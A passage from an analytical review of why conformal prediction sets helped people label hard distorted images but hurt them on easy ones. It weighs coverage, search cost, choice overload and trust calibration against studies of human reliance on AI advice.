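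In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove that the benefit of AI advice equals the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. If the penalty exceeds that value, people do worse with the advice than without it.

They then work out the value for a simple case in which a person estimates an unknown number and the loss is the squared error. The person and the AI each draw on a number of cues. The more cues someone has, the more precise their estimate, where precision means one divided by the variance. If $\tau_0$ is the precision of what everyone knows in advance, $\tau_H$ that of the person's own evidence and $\tilde\tau$ that of the part of the AI's evidence that is new to the person, the value of the advice is

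$$\frac{1}{\tau_0 + \tau_H} - \frac{1}{\tau_0 + \tau_H + \tilde\tau}$$

With $\tau_0 = 1$ and $\tilde\tau = 2$, the advice is worth 0.25 to a person whose own evidence has a precision of 1, but only 0.06 to one whose evidence has a precision of 4. If the second person already has half of the AI's cues, $\tilde\tau$ falls to 0.57 and the advice is worth 0.02. A person's knowledge therefore lowers the value of advice by leaving less error to remove, and may lower it further by overlapping with the AI's cues.

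The penalty grows when people overlook this overlap. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence and so counts the shared cues twice. This person still gains from any AI when the overlap is small, but when it is larger, a weak AI makes them less accurate than they would be with no advice. In these terms, the set's loss on easy distorted images must come from how people used it or from its lack of the softmax scores shown in the other displays, not from missing labels.

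Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested the theory directly by comparing two AI models that were equally accurate but differed in how much they added to what people know. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Both models had an average error of about 14%. One used only four features that people could interpret, such as living area and year built. The other also used two features that the researchers had relabeled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" to make them hard to interpret. The researchers calculated that, for an ideal decision-maker who already made the best possible use of people's own estimates, the second model would lower the error by 4.6 percentage points and the first by 2.0.

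In practice, the second model reduced people's error by 6.24 points and the first by 5.96, and the 95% intervals just overlap. These reductions are larger than the calculated ones because they start from people's actual estimates, which had more error to remove. The second model helped more, as predicted, but only slightly, even though it offered more than twice as much new information. The difference grew to 6.94 against 5.31 points when the display highlighted the features through which the model added to people's knowledge. People don't seem to pick out the part of the advice that is new to them automatically, which may also be why participants in the image-labeling experiment overlooked the right label in the set about half the time on hard distorted images.

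### People and classifiers that fail on different images

A display can help most if the classifier tends to be right where people are wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this by sorting items by who answers them correctly. Items that only the person gets right are the "opportunity", because the person could correct the AI. Items that only the AI gets right are the "risk", because handing them to the person could replace a right answer with a wrong one. The covariance between the two sets of errors is positive if people and the AI tend to fail on the same items, and zero if their errors are independent.

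On the distorted images in the labeling experiment, unaided people's errors were close to independent of the Top-1 label's errors. Unaided people were right on roughly 39% of the images where the label was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. Only the unaided person was right on about 18% of the images (the opportunity), and only the label was right on about 32% (the risk). Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right about 70% of the time. People reached 59% with the Top-1 display and 63% with the set, so with either display they still missed some images that the label or an unaided person got right.

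Research on vision suggests that this independence is typical of networks like the one in the experiment when images are badly degraded. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people's mistakes with those of several kinds of network on images from 16 categories. The study graded each distortion by how much it lowered human accuracy, because people have no fixed training set and so "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for them. It measured overlap with error consistency, which is 0 when two observers' mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images.

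For convolutional networks, the family that includes the Wide Residual Network, error consistency with people fell close to zero under severe blur and severe noise. People also often outperformed the models on heavily blurred images. On mildly distorted images, the networks' mistakes were more like people's. So as blur gets worse, the answers of a person and a network of this kind each add more information that the other lacks, at least until neither can recognize anything. This doesn't hold for every network, because models trained on images and text together made mistakes much more like people's under severe blur.

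Independent errors matter more when people don't know how good the AI is, as is usual with unfamiliar inputs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a rational person who believes that an AI's estimates have at least some relation to the truth, but doesn't know how strong. If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, combining the two estimates with a small weight on the AI's is sure to improve on the person's own. The weight is based on the weakest relation to the truth that the person considers possible.

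If errors in the advice are positively correlated with the person's own, the advice is guaranteed to help only when the person's estimate is noisy enough to outweigh that correlation, so it helps mainly because the person is poorly informed. Byun and Wilder's results cover numerical estimates and yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invest in a project, so they don't apply directly to choosing among 1,000 labels. But they give a reason to expect that a display of unknown quality is safest to use where people know least, or where the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

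Neither condition is guaranteed outside image labeling. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors people made in forecasting future events and those made by the language model GPT-5. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found relatively few items overall on which people could correct the AI, although human and AI errors hardly overlapped in one dataset.

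The gap between people and models on distorted images has also changed since the labeling experiment. Its classifier was trained only on ImageNet photographs, and blur or snow made it lose the right label. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web image collections contain many blurred and noisy pictures, so models trained on these collections are now familiar with such distortions. They created six stranger distortions, including mosaics of smaller pictures and photographs cut into bent vertical lines, and tested 58 models and 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, but people did better than every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines.

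With a classifier like that, a Top-1 or Top-10 display would contain the right label for many more of the blurred photographs, so a prediction set would add less coverage. The models' mistakes still differed from people's, with error consistency ranging from 0 to 0.4 in Li and colleagues' tests, so a person could still correct some of a strong model's errors. But a set would improve coverage only on images where the model ranks the right label too low for a fixed list to include it.

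## Second explanation: a list shortens the search on hard inputs and lengthens it on easy ones

Coverage can't explain why people did worst with the prediction set on easy distorted images. Another explanation is that a list changes how much people have to search. A person with no idea what a photograph shows has to search among 1,000 labels, and a list cuts that to a few dozen. A person who already has an answer doesn't need the list, but may read it anyway and end up choosing one of its wrong labels.

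### Recall, recognition and satisficing

Recognizing an answer is usually easier than recalling it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* gives the example of an amateur who can't name a plant but can identify it by comparing it with pictures on a short list. In the labeling experiment, people with no display had to think of a word to search for, while people with a list could read the names and look at example photographs.

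The lists seem to have replaced some of this searching. Zhang and colleagues found that 60% of people with the Top-1 display used the tree of categories to look for a better label, compared with 23% with the Top-10 display and 28% with the prediction set.

Reading a list also takes effort. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long sets increase cognitive load, or mental effort, and that this may encourage satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. A person labeling a dog might stop at a plausible breed and never reach the right one further down the list.

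Satisficing explains errors on hard images better than errors on easy ones. On easy distorted images, the right label always came first in the set, so someone who read in order and stopped at the first plausible label would usually have been right. On hard distorted images with shorter sets, the right label never came first, so stopping early was much riskier. Satisficing could still have caused errors on easy images if people read the labels out of order. For example, if the ranking ran down each of the grid's three columns, people who read across the rows would have seen some low-ranked labels early.

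### Ways to use a prediction set

A prediction set without scores doesn't show how likely each label is, so people have to find their own way of choosing from it. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies mathematically, based partly on what participants in the labeling experiment reported.

Some participants decided on a label first and then checked whether it was in the set. Hullman and colleagues model this as a person who starts with a probability $p(y)$ for each label $y$, sees a set $v$, and assumes that the right label is in $v$ with probability $1-\alpha$. The person's new belief is

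$$p(y \mid v) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{p(y)}{\sum_{y' \in v} p(y')} & \text{if } y \text{ is in } v \\[2ex] \alpha\,\dfrac{p(y)}{\sum_{y' \notin v} p(y')} & \text{if } y \text{ is not in } v \end{cases}$$

In their example, a person gives labels A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The person then sees the set {B, C}, which has 95% coverage, so B and C now share a probability of 0.95 and A keeps the remaining 0.05. B had two-thirds of the pair's original probability, so it gets 2/3 × 0.95 = 0.633, and C gets 1/3 × 0.95 = 0.317. The person favored A at first but now chooses B.

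This is not correct Bayesian updating, because the person treats average coverage as if it applied to this particular set and assumes that the classifier's possible sets never overlap, so that {B, C} and {A, B} could not both occur. Hullman and colleagues include the strategy because people may reason this way.

A variant extends the set to similar labels. If the set contains "minivan", the person also considers other kinds of car. Formally, the person adds every label within some distance $b$ of a label in the set, for example a few steps in the WordNet tree, and applies the same formula to the larger set. The larger set can include the right label when the original narrowly misses it. But if the right label is already in the original set, the extension only adds wrong labels to consider.

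Other people use the set to limit what they consider. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in the hospital. In the simplest model of this strategy, the person ignores labels outside the set and gives each label in it the same probability, $1/|v|$, where $|v|$ is the number of labels in the set. Participants in the labeling experiment must have done better than this on hard images, because they were right 45% of the time, and choosing at random from a set of 30 labels would have made them right about 3% of the time.

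A cautious person might instead consider the worst outcome each action could have if any label in the set might be true, and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule makes sense in medicine, where some mistakes are much worse than others, but it gives no guidance in the labeling experiment, where every wrong answer cost the same 25 cents.

### Checking a confident answer does no harm

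The verification formula shows what should happen when a person already knows the answer. Suppose someone gives one label a probability of 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over the remaining 999 labels. The classifier then offers a set of 17 labels, about the average length for easy distorted images, and the set includes the person's answer.

Each of the other 16 labels in the set started with a probability of about 0.00005, so together they had 0.0008. The new probability of the person's answer is

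$$0.95 \times \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.0008} \approx 0.949$$

Belief in the answer barely changes, and no other label is nearly as probable. This hardly depends on whether the person knows the coverage, which participants probably did not. If the person thought the set contained the correct label only half the time, belief in the answer would fall to about 0.5, but the person would still give the same answer because no other label would have a probability above 0.001.

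If the person's answer isn't in the set, the formula can lead them to abandon that answer. On easy images this would only help, because any answer outside the set was wrong.

Careful verification therefore can't explain the loss on easy images. Either reading the list hurt performance in a way the formula leaves out, or the extra labels gave people doubts that the formula doesn't justify. If such doubts led about one person in eight to ignore what they knew and pick a label from the set at random, that would account for the whole ten-point gap between the set and the Top-1 display.

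### When thinking has a cost

Economists use models of rational inattention to study people who could find out more but have to spend effort to do so. These people weigh the expected benefit of thinking against its cost, which the models usually measure by the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$\text{net payoff} = \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}] - \kappa\,(H_{before} - H_{after}), \qquad H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

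Here $\kappa$ is the effort needed to remove one bit of uncertainty, roughly the effort of answering one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Hullman and colleagues point out that working through all 1,000 labels may take more effort than a right answer is worth, in which case checking only a few is rational. They assume the prediction set narrows the options without any effort from the person, who can then concentrate on the labels in it. Some participants in the labeling experiment did report reading the set for possibilities before looking carefully at the image.

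By this formula, a person with no idea which of 1,000 labels is right has about 10 bits of uncertainty. If they completely trust a set of 17 labels, that falls to about 4 bits. The person who was 95% sure started with only 0.8 bits. They also had little reason to read the list, because at 25 cents per right answer, removing their last 5% of doubt was worth at most 1.25 cents.

A set that took no mental effort to use should never lower accuracy. In *Human and machine*, Boyaci, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020) model a person with limited attention who receives accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine without mental effort. In the journal version, they show that this information always raises overall accuracy, although some kinds of error may become more common. It can also make people think harder when their attention is most limited, for instance under time pressure.

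*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) assumes that more informative predictions take more attention to process. A simpler prediction can then lead to better decisions, even though it would be worse for someone with unlimited attention. The paper is about how developers should train a model, but the same reasoning could apply to displays. On an easy image, the Top-1 label is already right, so a longer list only adds reading. The extra reading can be worth the effort on a hard image, where the list may contain the right answer when the Top-1 display does not.

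Search length explains why a list might beat a single label on hard images and lose to it on easy ones, but not why the set beat the Top-10 display on hard distorted images, where the set was three to nine times as long. That advantage must come mainly from the set's higher coverage.

### What participants reported

At the end of the labeling experiment, participants could describe how they had chosen their answers. Two researchers split 585 descriptions between them, sorted them into categories, and discussed unclear cases. They set aside 41 that contained nothing useful. About 81% of the people who had a display reported consulting it. The table shows what share of all 150 people with each display described each strategy.

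| Reported strategy | Top-1 | Top-10 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the display first, then judged it | 17% | 32% | 39% |
| Formed an idea first, then checked the display | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Used the display only when the image was too hard | 8% | 25% | 10% |
| Relied only on their own judgment | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Using the display only for hard images would best avoid unnecessary reading. A quarter of people with the Top-10 display reported doing this, compared with a tenth of those with the set, who were more likely to start with the list. This could be one reason the set did worse on easy images. But each person wrote a single description for all 16 images, so we can't tell from the reports what they did on the easy ones. "Too hard" also means hard for the person, which could include the easy distorted images, since most people could not label them unaided.

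People's answers suggest that many used the set to limit their options. On the 12 distorted images, 48% of people with the set gave only answers that were in it, compared with 25% for the Top-10 display and 3% for the Top-1 display. On the four undistorted images, the figures were 90%, 95% and 39%. Staying within a list is harder over 12 images than over four, so these figures exaggerate how much less people relied on the lists for distorted images. If all people and images were alike, about 94% of individual answers on distorted images would have come from the set, compared with 97% on undistorted ones. For the Top-10 display, the figures would be 89% and 99%. People are also more likely to stay within a longer list by chance.

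### Labels that people overlooked

Zhang and colleagues report that when people answered wrongly on undistorted images, the set included the right label 60% of the time and the Top-10 display included it 80% of the time. They take this as a sign that more labels made it harder to tell the right label from the wrong ones.

The experiment's other results imply that the shares were even higher. The set lacked the right label for only 5% of the undistorted images, but people answered wrong 27% of the time. If each image came up about equally often, the set must have contained the right label in at least four-fifths of those errors. By the same reasoning, the share for the Top-10 display was at least 90%.

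The shares also don't measure which list was harder to use. If a display always contains the right label, every error counts as an overlooked label, even if errors are rare. A better measure is how often people failed to choose the right label when it was there. That rate works out to 23% to 28% for the set and 22% to 25% for the Top-10 display. People overlooked the right label about as often in the sets, which averaged 20 labels on these images, as in the list of ten.

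Zhang and colleagues inferred cognitive load rather than measuring it, mainly from the fall in accuracy between shorter and longer sets on hard undistorted images. But the images with longer sets were harder for people even with no display. People's answers to them were 3.83 steps from the right label on average, compared with 2.44 for the images with shorter sets. At least some of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from the images themselves.

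Results on the easy distorted images give more direct reason to doubt that length was the problem. If people did badly because they had too much to read, the loss should have been mostly in the half of these images with longer sets, but Zhang and colleagues found similar results for the two halves and combined them. The halves contain different images, so this doesn't rule out an effect of length, but it suggests that people had trouble even with quite short sets. The lack of softmax scores may have mattered more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores made the Top-10 display easier to use, and about half of the 35 people who reported trusting that display relied on high scores.

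### Experiments that measured time or varied length

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, timed 450 people on three tasks. One group identified everyday objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, another judged the emotion in Reddit comments, and a third classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. Within each task, people worked with no help, a fixed list of three labels or a conformal prediction set. They had no time limit for answering, but most of their pay was fixed, so they had a reason to work quickly.

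Lists did not consistently make people faster, as they should have if they simply shortened the search. The fixed lists made no statistically significant difference to response times on any task. People with prediction sets were significantly faster on the names task than people with no help or people with three labels, but on the emotion task, people with no help were fastest on average. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the effort of taking in a set can cancel the time it saves. The sets also improved accuracy most when they contained a single label, so their main benefit was not in helping people search through alternatives.

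A list could save little time in these tasks because all 10 or 20 possible labels were on the screen, so even people with no help could recognize the answer instead of recalling it. The average list had about two labels. A list might save much more time when there are 1,000 possible labels. Response times are also only an indirect measure of effort, since people can answer quickly because a choice is easy or because they have given up on it. Cresswell and colleagues did not record eye movements or ratings of effort.

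An experiment on writing emails with phrases suggested by software shows more clearly that reading suggestions takes time. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (2021), people took 2.4 seconds on average to find and select a phrase when they had one suggestion, 4.0 seconds with three and 5.5 seconds with six. The whole email took 196 seconds with no suggestions, 188 with one, 209 with three and 247 with six.

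The effect of a single suggestion depended on how easily people could write without it. Non-native English speakers took 215 seconds with one suggestion and 234 without, while native speakers took 148 seconds with one and 140 without. The search explanation predicts this pattern, because a suggestion should save time for people who have trouble finding the words and slow down people who already have them. The differences are small, though, and the study reports them only descriptively. It also measured speed, not whether people chose correctly.

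In that experiment, each extra suggestion added about 0.6 seconds to the search. On easy distorted images, the average set has about seven more labels than a Top-10 list, which would add about four seconds at the same rate. Participants in the labeling experiment spent about 75 seconds on each image, so the extra reading time alone seems too short to explain their lower accuracy, especially as single labels are usually quicker to read than phrases.

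*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* reports an experiment that separates the effect of set length from that of image difficulty. Its questionnaires paired each image with every set that a conformal method could produce from the classifier's scores, and people chose from the labels in the set. They were more accurate with smaller sets as long as the images were not too easy, so longer lists can lower accuracy even when the image stays the same. The exception for very easy images counts against the idea that long lists mainly hurt people who already know the answer. It better fits the verification example, in which a confident person keeps their answer however many other labels are in the set. There were only 16 possible labels, so much longer lists might still cause problems.

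### Choice overload

Consumer research has tested a related idea, choice overload, in which too many options can make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice. In the best-known experiment, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a jam-tasting table in a grocery store. When the table held six kinds of jam, 30% of the shoppers who stopped later bought some, compared with 3% when it held 24.

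The effect has been inconsistent. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.12. The small assortments averaged seven options and the large ones 34, about the same range as many of the prediction sets. Results varied widely between experiments, and published experiments were more likely to show overload than unpublished ones.

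Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 observations of 7,202 people and reached a different conclusion. They found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, or people are unsure what they want or trying to save effort. The overall effect was significant after accounting for these conditions. An average effect near zero is compatible with this if large assortments hurt some people and help others.

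The two analyses agree that people without clear preferences are more vulnerable. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people with strong preferences or expertise benefited from more options, probably because they could look for what they wanted and ignore the rest. This counts against the idea that a long list mainly harms people who already have an answer. But an encyclopedia entry, *Choice overload*, cites work by Hadar and Sood (2014) suggesting that sellers should offer more options where people feel ignorant, as with wine, and fewer where they feel knowledgeable, as with soft drinks.

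These studies are only a loose guide to labeling accuracy, because they mostly measured satisfaction or willingness to choose, and a shopper's choice of jam has no right answer. Still, they suggest another explanation for the loss on easy distorted images. Most people could not label those images unaided, so most of those who saw a set probably had no confident answer for the list to distract them from. The Top-1 display gave them the right label immediately, while the set left them to pick it out from several wrong ones.

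## Third explanation: set size tells people how far to trust the classifier

Even before people read the labels in a prediction set, a long list suggests that the classifier is unsure and that its first choice deserves less trust. This could lead people to look past a wrong top label on a hard distorted image, but also to doubt a correct one on an easy image that happens to have a long set. If people use sets this way, it would explain both the gain on hard images and the loss on easy ones.

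Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who assesses skin conditions from photographs and gathers more evidence when a prediction is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that set size may have helped people on hard distorted images by conveying relative uncertainty, but their experiment did not test this.

### Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call trust calibrated when it matches what an automated system can do. People overtrust a system if they expect more of it than it can do, and distrust it if they expect less. Resolution is how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of performance. Someone who puts 80% trust in every suggestion from an 80% accurate classifier is calibrated on average but has no resolution, because they can't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. A list that grows when the classifier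 is unsure could improve their resolution by showing them which suggestions to trust less.

Trust is an attitude, so experiments often measure reliance instead, which is how far people's answers follow the system's. Researchers have usually defined over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that these definitions lead to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

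To avoid this, they define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

$$\gamma = P(a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H})$$

Here $a$ is the final answer, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's answer and $y^{H}$ is the answer the person would have given alone. People over-rely if their $\gamma$ is higher than that of a rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-rely if it is lower. The performance they lose is made up of reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

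Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right in 60 and the person in 40, and a rational decision-maker could tell which cases are which. Ann follows the AI in 80 cases, including all 60 where it is right, so she gets 80 cases right and loses 20 through over-reliance. Ben follows the AI in 60 cases, which is the correct number, but it is right in only 50 of them. He also gets 80 cases right, but all of his loss is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell the cases apart. Trusting the AI less overall would therefore help Ann but not Ben.

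A warning that the classifier is unsure is only useful if it changes which answer is the better bet. Let $q$ be the probability that the top label is right and $h$ the probability that the person's own answer is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. When the two answers differ, the odds that the label is right rather than the person are

$$\frac{q\,(1-h)}{h\,(1-q)}$$

These odds are above 1 whenever $q$ is greater than $h$. A long set that lowers $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 should therefore make no difference to someone whose $h$ is 0.4, because the label is still the better choice.

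A useful warning could have made people much more accurate in the labeling experiment. Someone who accepted the top label on the easy distorted images and used their own judgment on the hard ones would have been right about 69% of the time, ten percentage points more than people with the Top-1 display.

### How much people could infer from set length

Across all the test images, set length was a good guide to difficulty. For each of the five distortions, Zhang and colleagues report a median of one or two labels on easy images and 41 to 63 on hard ones. Anyone who treated a list of 50 labels as a warning would usually have been right.

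Single-label sets were right 96% of the time on undistorted images, but less often on distorted ones. The researchers don't report the figure for distorted images, but their counts of easy and hard images allow an estimate. Assuming a single label is right whenever the image is easy, which reproduces the 96% for undistorted images, single-label sets were right for about 84% of the distorted images that received them. The estimates range from 74% for frost to 93% for defocus blur.

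Length was a weaker guide for the 80 images in the experiment, because the researchers deliberately included easy images with long sets. Among the distorted images, the easy ones with longer sets averaged 28 labels per set, and the hard ones with shorter sets averaged 30. The top label was right for all of these easy images and wrong for all of the hard ones. Someone who judged by length alone would have trusted the classifier about equally on both.

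If people judged by length, the loss on easy distorted images should have been mostly in the half with 28 labels. The two halves had similar results, which counts against both the trust explanation and the idea that people had too much to read.

List length is also a crude measure of how far ahead the top label is. In the earlier example of Adaptive Prediction Sets, the classifier gave its top label a score of 0.80 and the list still had 18 labels. A classifier that spread its scores almost evenly could produce a list of the same length. People with the Top-1 and Top-10 displays could see the top label's score directly.

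### Experiments with confidence scores

Several experiments have tested whether people adjust how much they rely on a model when they can see how confident it is. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status. They practiced on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, spread evenly over five levels of model confidence between 50% and 100%.

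Participants first gave their own answer and then decided whether to switch to the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it is right about similar individuals. This half switched more often than the other half only when the model was more than 80% confident. Participants who did not see the confidence switched at about the same rate at every level. Showing the confidence had this effect even on participants who had to decide whether to defer to the model without seeing its prediction.

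Despite this better-calibrated trust, the scores did not make people more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model. They were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so $q$ was always greater than $h$ in the odds above, and the best policy on average was to switch to the model's answer whatever the score. People rarely disagreed with the model when its confidence was high, and when its confidence was low, the cases were hard for people too, so their own answers were no better. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy expect confidence scores to help more when people and models fail on different cases, as they often did in the labeling experiment.

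Well-calibrated confidence scores may not always be the best to show. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found signs that people perform better when a model's confidence is shown as higher than it really is, even if the original confidence is well calibrated. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight. On the easy distorted images, where the top label was always right, anything that encouraged people to accept it would have raised accuracy. The softmax scores in the Top-1 and Top-10 displays may have done this, while a long list without scores could have had the opposite effect. On hard images, the same encouragement would have hurt accuracy.

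Under-reliance still appears in recent experiments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After they saw its answers, their own accuracy was only 49.8%, far below what they could have expected from always accepting them. With explanations, accuracy was no better, at 48.8%, although people became more confident. The more confident participants were before seeing the AI's answer, the less likely they were to adopt one that conflicted with theirs, and each additional point of confidence cut the odds by about 42%. The study was small, with about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics.

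People may also misunderstand uncertainty displays. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed nurses and shift planners forecasts of staffing needs with 95% prediction intervals. Participants often misinterpreted the intervals, and the uncertainty made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence is sensible when a forecast is uncertain, but it can't improve decisions much if people misread which forecasts are uncertain.

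The format of the uncertainty display seems to matter. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when they saw the model's uncertainty as a frequency. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also used frequencies. Participants in the labeling experiment had only a less explicit cue, the length of each list.

### Advice on unfamiliar inputs

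The experiments so far used familiar inputs, or at least did not deliberately vary familiarity. If people could tell that an input was unlike a model's training data, they might become more cautious even without the display.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with three datasets and 1,296 participants for each. For two, participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend or violate the terms of their release. The researchers trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were unfamiliar to them. For the third, participants identified a person's profession from a short online biography, and biographies under 281 characters were unfamiliar. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

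The models' accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar defendants and 7 points lower on the unfamiliar biographies. People's answers also matched the models' about 10 points less often on the unfamiliar defendants. For one of the two datasets, people were less likely to agree with the model's mistakes on unfamiliar defendants in every condition of the experiment, which looks like healthy skepticism.

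But the experiment included people who never saw the models' predictions, and their answers also matched the models' less often on unfamiliar defendants. In the other dataset, the drop was statistically significant for these people but not in two of the three conditions where people saw the predictions. So distrust of the models' advice can't explain the lower agreement, because people's own judgments had less in common with the models' on younger defendants. Guo and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by counting only cases in which the person would have given a different answer.

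For the biographies, agreement was less than four points higher on the unfamiliar cases, and clearly higher in only one condition. Liu and colleagues suggest that short biographies left people unsure of the profession, so they turned to the model. This happened even though the model was less accurate on short biographies. People with advice did not significantly outperform the model alone in any of the three tasks, on either familiar or unfamiliar cases.

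Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, found a similar response to covariate shift. People relied more on a model for unfamiliar inputs because they thought their own performance was worse on those inputs. Zhang and colleagues quote two labeling participants who described the same habit of going with the classifier's label when they couldn't make out the picture. This works well only if the classifier can recognize a blurred photograph that the person can't.

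*Warnings and Endorsements*, a more recent study of numerical predictions, addresses the same concern. It examines the hypothesis that people adjust an AI's predictions by similar amounts whether or not a case resembles the AI's training data, when they should adjust more on unusual cases. The warnings and endorsements in the title are messages that could help people tell these cases apart, and a prediction set that grows on unfamiliar inputs could help in a similar way.

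*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who get little feedback about a model also judge it by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. In the labeling experiment, a person who recognized a minivan through the blur could check whether the display included "minivan". On the hard distorted images with longer sets, the sets nearly always contained the right label and the Top-10 lists rarely did, so people with the set would have found their own answer in the display far more often. This could have made them trust the classifier more, even though the sets were long.

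### Hedged answers from language models

A language model can express uncertainty more directly than a list can, for instance by beginning an answer with "I'm not sure". In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), such wording made people less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them. Whether that helps depends on which answers include the warning.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) separated the effect of hedging from the effect of hedging in the right places. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. The AI, OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1, chose the right piece in only about 36% of turns. Participants judged whether the AI had chosen correctly and said whether they would accept the move. In the conditions below,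 participants could not see the pieces the AI had placed.

One group of participants read the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the person's description. A second group read messages that precisely described the chosen piece. For a third group, the researchers added hedges to the messages for about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. For a fourth, they added hedges where the AI's stated beliefs about the pieces were most spread out.

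| Message | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With description | 79% | 57% |
| With description and hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| With description and hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

Perfectly targeted hedges, which required the researchers to know the answers, led people to reject many more wrong placements and only slightly more right ones. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on wrong placements, barely more than the 64% or so expected from random hedging. With these hedges, people accepted fewer right placements than they did with the description alone, and were no better at telling right from wrong. They accepted 49% of the right placements that were hedged by mistake, compared with 87% of the same placements without a hedge.

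In Guo and colleagues' terms, the badly targeted hedges lowered reliance without reducing discrimination loss. A long prediction set on an easy image could do similar harm by casting doubt on a correct label. But the effect in the labeling experiment was much smaller. On the easy distorted images, people gave the classifier's top label only about ten points less often with the set than with the Top-1 display. Either a long list is a much milder warning than a sentence expressing doubt, or many people did not take it as a warning.

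Set length was also better targeted than these hedges, at least in the full collection of distorted images, where the typical hard image had a set more than 20 times as long as the typical easy one. A classifier whose sets grow for the right images could therefore offer something closer to the third row of the table than to the fourth, but only if people notice the length and draw the right conclusion from it.

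### Signs of trust in the labeling data

Zhang and colleagues did not ask people for an answer before showing them the display, so they could not calculate a reliance level as Guo and colleagues define it. The closest substitute is the earlier estimate of how many answers came from the display, which assumes that all people and images were alike. The table includes the same estimate for the Top-1 display and shows each estimate next to how often that display contained the right label.

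| Display | Answers from the display, undistorted | Answers from the display, distorted | Right label in display, undistorted | Right label in display, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 79% | 75% | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Top-10 | 99% | 89% | 97.5% | 70% |
| Set | 97% | 94% | 95% | 95% |

With the Top-1 display, the estimated rate fell by only four points while the label's accuracy fell by 20. Still, people distinguished good labels from bad ones to some extent. They gave the top label for 90% of the easy distorted images, which implies they gave it for roughly 60% of the hard ones, where it was nearly always wrong. They may have rejected it because they recognized the object or because its score was low.

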